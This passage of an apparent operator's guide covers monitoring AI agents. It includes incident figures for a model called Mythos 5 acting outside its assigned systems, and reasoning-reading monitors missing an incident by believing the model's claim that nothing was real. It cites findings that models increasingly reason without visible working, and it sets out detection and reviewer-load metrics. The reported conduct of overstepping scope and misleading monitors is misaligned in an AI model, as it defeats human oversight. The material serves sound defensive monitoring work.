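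Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. Ending the run is therefore a safer response to an alarm than sending the agent a warning.

### Written reasoning as a source for monitors

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor that reads it may detect a plan before the first harmful tool call. To test how reliable this is, Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old incidents. The monitors that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably, but those that read written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's statement that nothing was real.

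Written reasoning is also becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected. Recent models can solve much harder mathematics problems than earlier ones without writing down any working, so less of what they do passes through text that a monitor could read. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning includes when told to. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the second result comes from tests with explicit instructions and that AISI gives no figures for how often anything similar happens in real use.

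An operator should still collect an agent's written reasoning, which exposed the other incidents that Anthropic analysed in depth. But innocent-looking reasoning does not justify dismissing an alarm set off by the agent's actions.

### Measuring a monitoring system

Time to detection runs from the action until someone who can respond knows about it. It was over two months for the false tip and about seven months for the January incident. The time until the affected people hear is worth recording separately, since the police cared about when they learned of the tip, not when Anthropic did. An average detection time leaves out problems that nobody has found yet. An organisation can get a fairer figure by planting harmless test cases, as it would to measure its reviewers' sensitivity, and timing how long each takes to reach a person.

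The share of runs read depends on what counts as reading. Anthropic's simple scan covered all 481 million transcripts, but Claude reviewed only 1.9% of them, so an accurate report would give a figure for each stage. The total number of runs also has to be right. The first search missed some transcripts because they were not on anyone's list of tests with internet access. An operator can check its list against an outside count, such as the number of calls on the model provider's bill.

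The third measure, false alarms per reviewer, shows whether people can keep up. An operator can improve it by making the monitor less sensitive, so it means little without the share of planted cases that the monitor catches. Suppose the 100,000 runs in the earlier example all happen in one day. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on alarms, at five minutes each, can judge 72, so 1,009 alarms a day require 14 reviewers. With only ten, 289 alarms remain each day. After ten days the backlog is four days' work, and if the reviewers take alarms in order, a new one waits four days before anyone looks at it. By then, even the longest run that Anthropic investigated, which lasted 34 hours, would have ended.
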